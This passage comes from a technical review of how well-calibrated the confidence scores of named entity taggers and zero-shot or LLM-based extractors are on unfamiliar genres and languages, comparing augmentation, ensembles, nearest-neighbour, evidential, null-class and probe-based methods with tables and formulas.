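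They also report that the largest improvement within a genre is the telephone tagger's, at 6.01 points. But their table shows a drop from 31.17 to 25.71, or 5.46 points. The same tagger's improvement on broadcast news, which is out of domain, is 6.01 points.

Both improvements came with worse tagging. With masked-entity replacement, the telephone tagger's F1 fell from 69.5% to 63.5% on its own genre and from 59.1% to 49.6% on broadcast news. Because this ECE does not count missed names, it can fall even when the tagger becomes less useful.

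Masked-entity replacement clearly hurt the taggers on telephone conversations. The newswire tagger's error rose from 27.8 to 33.9 points and its F1 fell from 72.6% to 62.4%, while the other two taggers' errors rose by 3 to 4 points. On the remaining targets, the three taggers' errors changed by about 1.5 points at most.

Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that the generated sentences stay too close to the training set. This is plausible, because putting new names in a newswire sentence doesn't change its genre.

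The effects across languages are also small. These are the ECEs for taggers trained on English MultiCoNER data.

| Method | English | German | Spanish | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Label smoothing | 28.5 | 31.5 | 31.4 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.6 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Token replacement | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
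| Entity replacement | 28.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| Synonym replacement | 28.2 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Masked-entity replacement | 28.5 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 50.8 |

Synonym replacement gave the best calibration in Hindi and Bangla, but its gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points were no larger than the standard deviations between training runs. In Hindi it also raised F1 from 37.3% to 42.3%, so the tagger became noticeably better but remained almost as overconfident.

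Hashimoto and colleagues propose that augmentation helps more when the generated sentences have low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them high probability. The MultiCoNER results don't fit this well. Masked-entity replacement produced sentences with lower perplexity than token or synonym replacement did, but it had higher calibration error than either method in all five languages.

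### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained taggers. It can reveal uncertainty that a single tagger's probabilities don't show, because different taggers often make different mistakes. However, every sentence has to pass through all of them.

*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* trains one model to imitate the ensemble, which avoids running several models at prediction time. Suppose five taggers give "Siemens" a B-ORG probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The single model then learns to predict their average, 0.7, instead of 1. On NER and machine translation, the distilled models kept much of the ensembles' advantage in accuracy and calibration, and occasionally exceeded it. The method also needs no separate labelled data for calibration.

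A model trained to imitate an ensemble on source sentences doesn't learn where the ensemble's members would disagree on a new genre. Distillation uses the ensemble's predictions and needs no gold labels, so unlabelled text from the new genre could in principle supply examples of that disagreement.

The closest evidence on ensembles under shift is from Ulmer and colleagues, whose ensemble of LSTM taggers was much better calibrated than a single LSTM on the new Finnish text, but slightly worse on the small set of Danish tweets. The results may differ for pretrained taggers.

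### Distance to the training data

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, lower a tagger's confidence when a word is unlike the training data or when similar training words have other labels. They first store the encoder's vector and the correct label for every word in the training set. For each new word, the method finds the K stored vectors closest to it and calculates a weight W:

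W = (α / K) · Σₖ exp(−dₖ / τ) + λ · (S / K + b)

Here dₖ is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and S is the number of neighbours whose label matches the tagger's prediction. The first term shrinks as the neighbours get farther away, and the second shrinks as fewer labels match. The method multiplies all raw scores by W before the softmax, so W acts like 1/T in temperature scaling, but with a separate value for each word. A positive W never changes the predicted label. The method fits α, τ, λ and b on labelled source data, so it needs no target text.

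In this invented example, the tagger chooses between two labels whose scores differ by 6, which gives an original confidence of 0.998. The parameters are α = λ = 0.5, τ = 10 and b = 0, with 32 neighbours.

| Distance to all neighbours | All 32 agree | 8 of 32 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Hashimoto and colleagues trained a tagger on OntoNotes broadcast news and tested it on newswire and telephone conversations. The table gives ECE in points, averaged over five training runs.

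| Method | Broadcast news | Newswire | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 17.1 | 21.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 12.8 | 19.7 |
| Label smoothing | 6.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.8 | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| Density-aware calibration | 1.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, distance term only | 3.4 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, both terms | 1.8 | 7.5 | 14.2 |

Density-aware calibration also uses distances to the nearest training examples, but it measures them in every layer of the encoder and ignores the labels. Its results differ so little from those of the full nearest-neighbour method that the differences may be due to chance. Most of the benefit on the new genres therefore seems to come from distance, while agreement between labels adds about a point or less.

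The paper describes the NER measurement in two ways, once as covering all tokens and once as using entity confidences, each the product of the entity's token confidences. The table seems to report entity-level errors, since an overconfident tagger would have to mislabel at least 21% of tokens to reach a token-level ECE of 21 points. Dawkins and Nejadgholi measured a token-level ECE of less than one point for a similar transfer to telephone conversations.

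Most of the correction's benefit also appears without a shift. It removes 6.0 points on broadcast news, the source domain, compared with 9.6 on newswire and 7.1 on telephone conversations, so only 3.5 and 1.0 points go beyond the improvement on the source. In the worst bin on telephone conversations, the gap falls only from 42.6 to 39.8 points.

Ranking improves less than calibration. Hashimoto and colleagues measure ranking by how much the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeds that of a perfect ranking. The distance term alone reduces this excess by about 20% on broadcast news and 14% on each of the new genres. Adding the label term makes the ranking worse again. With 37 labels, even a correct prediction may have many neighbours with different labels, which lowers its confidence too much.

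Zheng and colleagues concluded from their financial texts that simple probability baselines are hard to beat on familiar text but not under shift. The distance-based correction beats the plain probabilities on both kinds of text, but the proportional improvement is smaller under shift.

Searching for neighbours takes time because a tagger needs a search for every token, whereas a text classifier needs only one per text. Processing the newswire test set took 10.5 seconds instead of 5.8. Density-aware calibration took 326 seconds because it searches in every layer. Storing the vectors for the broadcast news training set takes 636 megabytes, which compression reduces to 10.

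Faster approximate searches worsen calibration only slightly. The most aggressive combination found just 0.04% of the true nearest neighbours on newswire, yet the ECE rose only from 7.5 to 8.1 points. The correction evidently doesn't need the exact neighbours. Stored words from roughly the right region may be enough to judge whether a prediction is typical.

### Evidential learning

Evidential learning replaces the softmax with a layer that estimates how much evidence there is for each label. The network outputs a non-negative number e(k) for each of K labels, from which the probabilities and a separate uncertainty u follow:

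S = Σₖ (e(k) + 1), p(k) = (e(k) + 1) / S, u = K / S

Here S is the total evidence plus the number of labels. With nine labels, as in CoNLL 2003, evidence of 91 for one label and none for the others gives that label a probability of 0.92 and an uncertainty of 0.09. If the evidence is only 1, the probability is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.9. Low evidence for every label therefore always leads to low confidence, which is not true of softmax.

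In E-NER, Zhang and colleagues make two changes to training for named entity recognition. The first gives more weight to tokens whose correct label has little evidence, so that the many tokens outside names don't dominate. The second rewards high uncertainty on tokens that the model gets wrong. They use these tokens as a substitute for unfamiliar text, but acknowledge that the two differ.

On text like the training data, E-NER lowered the BERT tagger's ECE from 8.5 to 7.4 points on CoNLL newswire and from 10.5 to 6.0 on OntoNotes. For harder text, Zhang and colleagues report F1, which measures how well a model recognizes names rather than how well it is calibrated. E-NER raised the F1 of a span classifier, which labels whole stretches of text, from 71.6% to 75.6% on tweets, from 81.8% to 83.6% on names with typos, and from 64.4% to 69.7% on unseen names. The paper's only evidence about calibration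 on a new domain is a reliability diagram for Wikipedia text, where E-NER's curve is closer to the diagonal than softmax's.

They also report that the AUROC of the BERT tagger's confidence on another domain rose from 0.67 to 0.77. They describe this in the main text as detecting unfamiliar entities, but define it in the appendix as separating correct predictions from wrong ones. If the appendix is right, the figures for the ordinary systems also measure the detection of errors, not of unfamiliar entities.

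An independent test was less favourable to E-NER. In their nearest-neighbour experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues measured higher ECEs for E-NER than for the uncorrected tagger on broadcast news (8.0 points against 7.8), newswire (17.4 against 17.1) and telephone conversations (25.4 against 21.2). They used a different encoder from the original study, so E-NER's benefit may depend on the model.

### Softer boundaries

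Annotators often disagree about where a name begins or ends, for example whether it includes a title. Zhu and Li (2022), in *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition*, therefore train span classifiers on targets that move a share ε of the probability from the annotated span to nearby spans. With ε = 0.1, the annotated span "Maria Lopez" gets a target probability of 0.9, and nearby spans such as "Maria" and "Maria Lopez joined" share the remaining 0.1.

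The smoothing Zhu and Li tested lowered the entity-level ECE from 7.2 to 1.3 points on CoNLL 2003 and from 6.3 to 3.4 on OntoNotes. With ε = 0.3, the models became underconfident. Zhu and Li trained and tested on the same datasets, so the results don't show whether the improvement carries over to a new genre. A fixed amount of smoothing can't suit two genres equally well if the tagger's accuracy differs greatly between them but its confidence doesn't.

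Zhu and Li also observed that the loss on development data began to rise late in training while F1 was still improving. They suspect that the model was becoming more confident in its mistakes. Early uncertainty anchored calibration, a method from October 2026, addresses a similar problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the method had a lower ECE than most alternatives on increasingly corrupted images. Another test, also unrelated to tagging, used a language model trained on one set of exam questions and applied to three others.

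### How much of the gap closes

The next table compares each gain with the rise in error that the shift caused. It shows the method with the lowest error on each target, excluding temperature scaling. This makes the methods look better than they would in practice, because a user without labelled target text couldn't choose the best one in advance.

| Transfer | Source, no correction | Target, no correction | Target, best method |
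|---|---|---|---|
| Three OntoNotes taggers → other genres | 14.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 (label smoothing) |
| Telephone → other genres | 31.2 | 39.0 | 36.7 (masked-entity replacement) |
| English → Hindi | 28.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 (synonym replacement) |
| English → Bangla | 28.3 | 49.6 | 47.7 (synonym replacement) |
| Broadcast news → newswire | 7.8 | 17.1 | 7.5 (nearest neighbours) |
| Broadcast news → telephone | 7.8 | 21.2 | 14.2 (nearest neighbours) |

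Augmentation removes 5% of the increase in Hindi and 9% in Bangla. For the telephone tagger it removes 30% but lowers F1. The nearest-neighbour correction removes the whole increase on newswire and about half of it on telephone conversations, but both transfers start from the same source genre, and neither involves web text or another language. After correction, the tagger's error is still about four times as high on newswire as on broadcast news (7.5 points versus 1.8), so a confidence threshold chosen on broadcast news would be less reliable on newswire.

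## Are zero-shot and generative entity extractors better calibrated on unfamiliar text?

There is little evidence so far that zero-shot and generative extractors are better calibrated on unfamiliar text. Zero-shot extractors tend to be badly overconfident, although their confidence scores often distinguish correct from incorrect extractions quite well.

An ordinary tagger has a fixed set of labels, so it can't find drugs or car models unless someone trains it to. Zero-shot extractors take the names of the entity types as part of their input. GLiNER, a family of small encoders, reads the type names together with the text and scores each span against each type. This becomes slow with many types, so Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2026), in *The Million-Label NER*, encode the type names separately and store the vectors in advance. Generative extractors are language models that write out a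 list of entities, as Qwen2.5 did on the financial texts.

Zero-shot and generative entity extractors learn from very broad data, and people mostly use them on collections that were not in their training data. There is often no source genre to compare with, so when calibration error on a benchmark is high, we can't tell how much of it comes from a shift.

### GLiNER on three kinds of text

*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* tests three sizes of GLiNER, without fine-tuning, on 300 sentences of CoNLL newswire, 300 sentences from WNUT (noisy online posts with many new names) and 93 long news articles. The ECEs are in points, before and after temperature scaling.

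| Model | AUROC, CoNLL | WNUT | News articles | ECE, CoNLL | WNUT | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 24 → 11 | 36 → 19 | 38 → 23 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 27 → 10 | 47 → 18 | 45 → 28 |
| Large | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 25 → 9 | 35 → 13 | 29 → 17 |

From newswire to online posts, the uncorrected calibration error rises by 10 to 20 points, while the AUROC stays the same or improves. GLiNER-medium has the largest error on the posts, about 47 points. It is overconfident in every bin, so this error equals its average confidence minus its precision, and at most 53% of the names it extracts from the posts can be right. Its F1 of 45% requires a precision of at least 29%, so its average confidence is at least 76%.

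Temperature scaling removes between 38% and 64% of the error, but the study doesn't specify what data the temperature was fitted on. It describes separate validation and test data only for the abstention thresholds. If the temperatures were fitted on the test collections, they depend on labels that a user with a new genre wouldn't have. The results therefore don't show that a temperature fitted on one text works on another.

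Temperature scaling also has a limit here, because the study converts each confidence p back into a raw score, presumably ln(p / (1 − p)), before dividing by the temperature. With that formula, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73 at a temperature of 3 and 0.57 at 10, but never drops below 0.5. If fewer than half of the extracted names are right, no temperature can bring confidences that start above 0.5 down to the accuracy. This may be one reason more error remains on the posts and articles than on newswire.

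Some of the overconfidence probably comes from annotation rules that GLiNER is not given. For example, the guidelines determine whether a city name that stands for a football club is a place or an organisation. On CoNLL, GLiNER-small has an F1 of 89% for people but only 61% for organisations and 63% for places.

The study concludes that GLiNER's confidence does not detect unfamiliar text. GLiNER-small's average confidence in a document had a rank correlation with F1 of 0.30 on CoNLL and 0.46 on WNUT, but almost no correlation with the share of unseen names. However, "unseen" seems to mean absent from the benchmark's own training set, which GLiNER was not fine-tuned on, so the test can't show how GLiNER's confidence changes on names that are new to GLiNER. By this definition, 98% of the WNUT names are also unseen, which leaves little variation to correlate with confidence.

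It is modestly useful for choosing whole documents. Sending the less certain half of the news articles to GLiNER-large gave an F1 about 2 points higher than sending a random half. On the other two collections, the difference was within the noise.

### Correcting the "no entity" class

Part of an extractor's overconfidence can come from how it is trained. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found and corrected such a bias in CALON, an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters. For every span of up to 32 tokens, CALON divides the probability among the requested types and a null class meaning "no entity".

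Nearly all spans belong to the null class. To keep them from dominating the training, Wang and colleagues gave them a weight ω of 0.1 in the loss. Take a group of spans that look alike to the model, of which a share π are not entities. If q is the probability the model gives to the null class, the average loss is

−ω · π · ln q − (1 − π) · ln(1 − q),

ignoring the choice of type. It is lowest when

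q / (1 − q) = ω · π / (1 − π).

The model therefore learns odds for the null class that are ten times too low, even on its own training data.

| Share of spans that are entities | Probability the model learns |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.71 |

The correction has three steps:

1. Add ln(1/ω), here ln 10 = 2.30, to the raw score of the null class. This multiplies its odds by ten and leaves the relative odds of the entity types unchanged.
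2. Divide all raw scores by a temperature, fitted again on held-out data from the training sources.
3. Choose a new threshold for extraction on the same data. CALON extracts a span if the total probability of all requested types exceeds the threshold, then assigns the most probable type.

A temperature alone can't correct this bias, because it scales all gaps between scores by the same factor. For spans that are entities half the time, the scores should be equal, but the bias makes them differ by 2.30, and no finite temperature can reduce that gap to zero.

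The next table gives the ECE over extracted entities for some of the 15 NER benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used none of them for training or calibration.

| Text | No correction (points) | Null-class correction only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 25 | 16 |
| Scientific papers (SciER) | 24 | 15 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioRED) | 21 | 13 |
| Film queries (MIT Movie) | 40 | 32 |
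| Measurements (MeasEval) | 62 | 49 |
| Personal data in legal text (SPY) | 59 | 56 |
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 33 | 27 |

Refitting the temperature lowers the average further, to 23 points, while F1 barely changes (from 61.5% to 61.2%). The uncorrected model already had a temperature fitted on the training sources, so the 33 points remained even after ordinary temperature scaling.

The first row provides the in-domain baseline that the GLiNER study lacks. Before the null-class correction, the average error is 8 points higher on the benchmarks than on the training sources. Afterward the gap grows to 11 points, because the correction reduces error more on the sources. The correction usefully repairs a fault in training and needs no target labels, but it doesn't close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

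The SPY result suggests a different problem. If CALON is overconfident in every bin there, its F1 of 53% and its ECE of 59 points imply a precision of 36% to 41% and a recall of at least 75%. It would then be finding most of the labelled items and extracting many others with near certainty. This would happen if the benchmark leaves unlabelled many items that CALON learned to extract, and no adjustment based on the training sources could account for that in advance. The experiment used only English text and one training run.

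### Stated confidence and agreement

Users of commercial language models often can't see token probabilities. They can instead ask the model for a confidence from 0 to 100, or measure the agreement between repeated outputs, as the self-consistency score did for Qwen2.5. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) compared these two methods on models extracting attackers, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from long reports about cyberattacks.

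The table shows ECEs in points for the larger part of the collection, 222 reports.

| Model | Entities | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Attackers | 53.4 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 85.1 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Techniques | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attackers | 65.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 93.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Techniques | 67.5 | 32.9 |

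A more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better, with errors of 63 to 94 points for stated confidence.

These errors are large partly because the reference labels include only the main entities of each attack. Qian had other language models judge a sample of 360 extractions, then weighted the results to represent all extractions. By this estimate, 66% were background mentions, 20% were relevant but missing from the reference labels, and only 1% had no support in the text. Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but the categories include correct extractions and add up to 100%, so they must be shares of everything extracted. Counting the relevant but unlabeled extractions as correct would raise accuracy from about 10% to 30%. The average stated confidence was 80 or more, so it would still be at least 50 points too high.

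Agreement was also the more dependable way to rank extractions. On the remaining 93 reports, keeping the 30% of extractions with the highest agreement raised precision by 12 to 23 points, depending on the model and entity type. Ranking by stated confidence instead raised it by only 4 to 7 points for DeepSeek and by 8 to 32 points for GLM. For attackers, GLM's stated confidence worked better than agreement.

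Qian then tested 30 newer reports, which is the closest this experiment comes to a shift. The ranking still raised precision for both models and all three entity types, but fixed thresholds did not transfer. One remedy is to keep the share of accepted predictions constant. If 30% of the old predictions were above the threshold, the new threshold is the value that 30% of the new predictions exceed. This requires no labels, but it does not control how many of the accepted predictions are right. It worked well for techniques. Qian attributes the differences that remained for the other two types to the difficulty of the reports.

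High agreement can also come from a misleading sentence. Qian inserted a sentence that linked a fake vulnerability to the attack, and the two models accepted the link in 96% and 100% of 45 tests. This is not clearly an error, because an extractor is supposed to report what a text states. Linking the two is an error when the sentence explicitly calls the vulnerability unrelated, but DeepSeek still did so in 27% of tests and GLM in 4%.

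Qian could not test token probabilities because the services removed them. Qwen2.5's token probabilities were badly calibrated on the financial texts, but calibration varies widely when models classify user requests, a different task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, a 2026 evaluation of 41 models, reports an ECE of 6.6 points for one version of Qwen2.5 and 76.8 for a smaller model, SmolLM2. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in five of eight comparisons and improved it in three.

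*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model. Its system extracts fields from scanned documents and combines token probabilities with a check of whether the extracted value matches the scanned text. This check would catch invented values, but not the background mentions that dominate in Qian's reports.

### Confidence probes across languages

For generative models in languages other than English, the evidence comes from question answering, not entity extraction. The probe in *Shared Doubt* forms a weighted average h of the model's internal vectors from all layers and computes the confidence as

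p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b))),

where training determines the layer weights, v and b. The researchers trained it on French answers marked right or wrong, then applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table shows three of them for Qwen3 8B on short factual questions, with ECE in points.

| Confidence | AUROC, Spanish | Russian | Japanese | ECE, Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
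| French-trained probe | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 61 | 62 | 56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 59 | 61 | 72 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The probe has a far lower ECE than token probabilities or stated confidence, but in Japanese the token probabilities rank answers much better than the probe does. On a second set of questions, the probe's ECE was 21 points in Spanish and 42 in Russian, so its calibration doesn't transfer reliably.

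The low calibration errors in the last row are misleading. Qwen3 answered only 18% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 13% in Russian and 12% in Japanese, and the ECEs are almost equal to these accuracies. A method that gives nearly every answer a probability close to 0 would produce these ECEs.

Other multilingual results are even further from tagging. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) includes a benchmark with 122 languages, but its main measurements use multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability of the chosen option. An extractor has no short list of options, because it must also decide where each name begins and ends. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* cites a finding that calibration examples in several languages partly reduced the errors of question-answering models outside English. Nobody seems to have tried multilingual calibration examples, or a French-trained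 probe, on extracted entities.

### Comparison with trained taggers

The closest comparison is on CoNLL newswire. For models trained on CoNLL, Jagannatha and Yu measured an uncorrected ECE of 3.7 points with their tagger, and Zhu and Li measured 7.2 with a span classifier. The three GLiNER models have calibration errors of 24 to 27 points, measured on only 300 sentences. All these figures cover predicted entities and require exact boundaries and types. They show how much calibration a user loses by not training on the target text, but not which system is better calibrated on text that is new to both.

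GLiNER may, however, be better at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones. Its AUROC on online posts is between 0.78 and 0.85, while the BERT tagger trained on company filings reached 0.62 on tweets. GLiNER's broader training could explain the difference, but the posts and entity types were different, and the BERT tagger had little training data. A direct test would run GLiNER and a CoNLL-trained tagger on the same WNUT sentences and score only the entity types they share.
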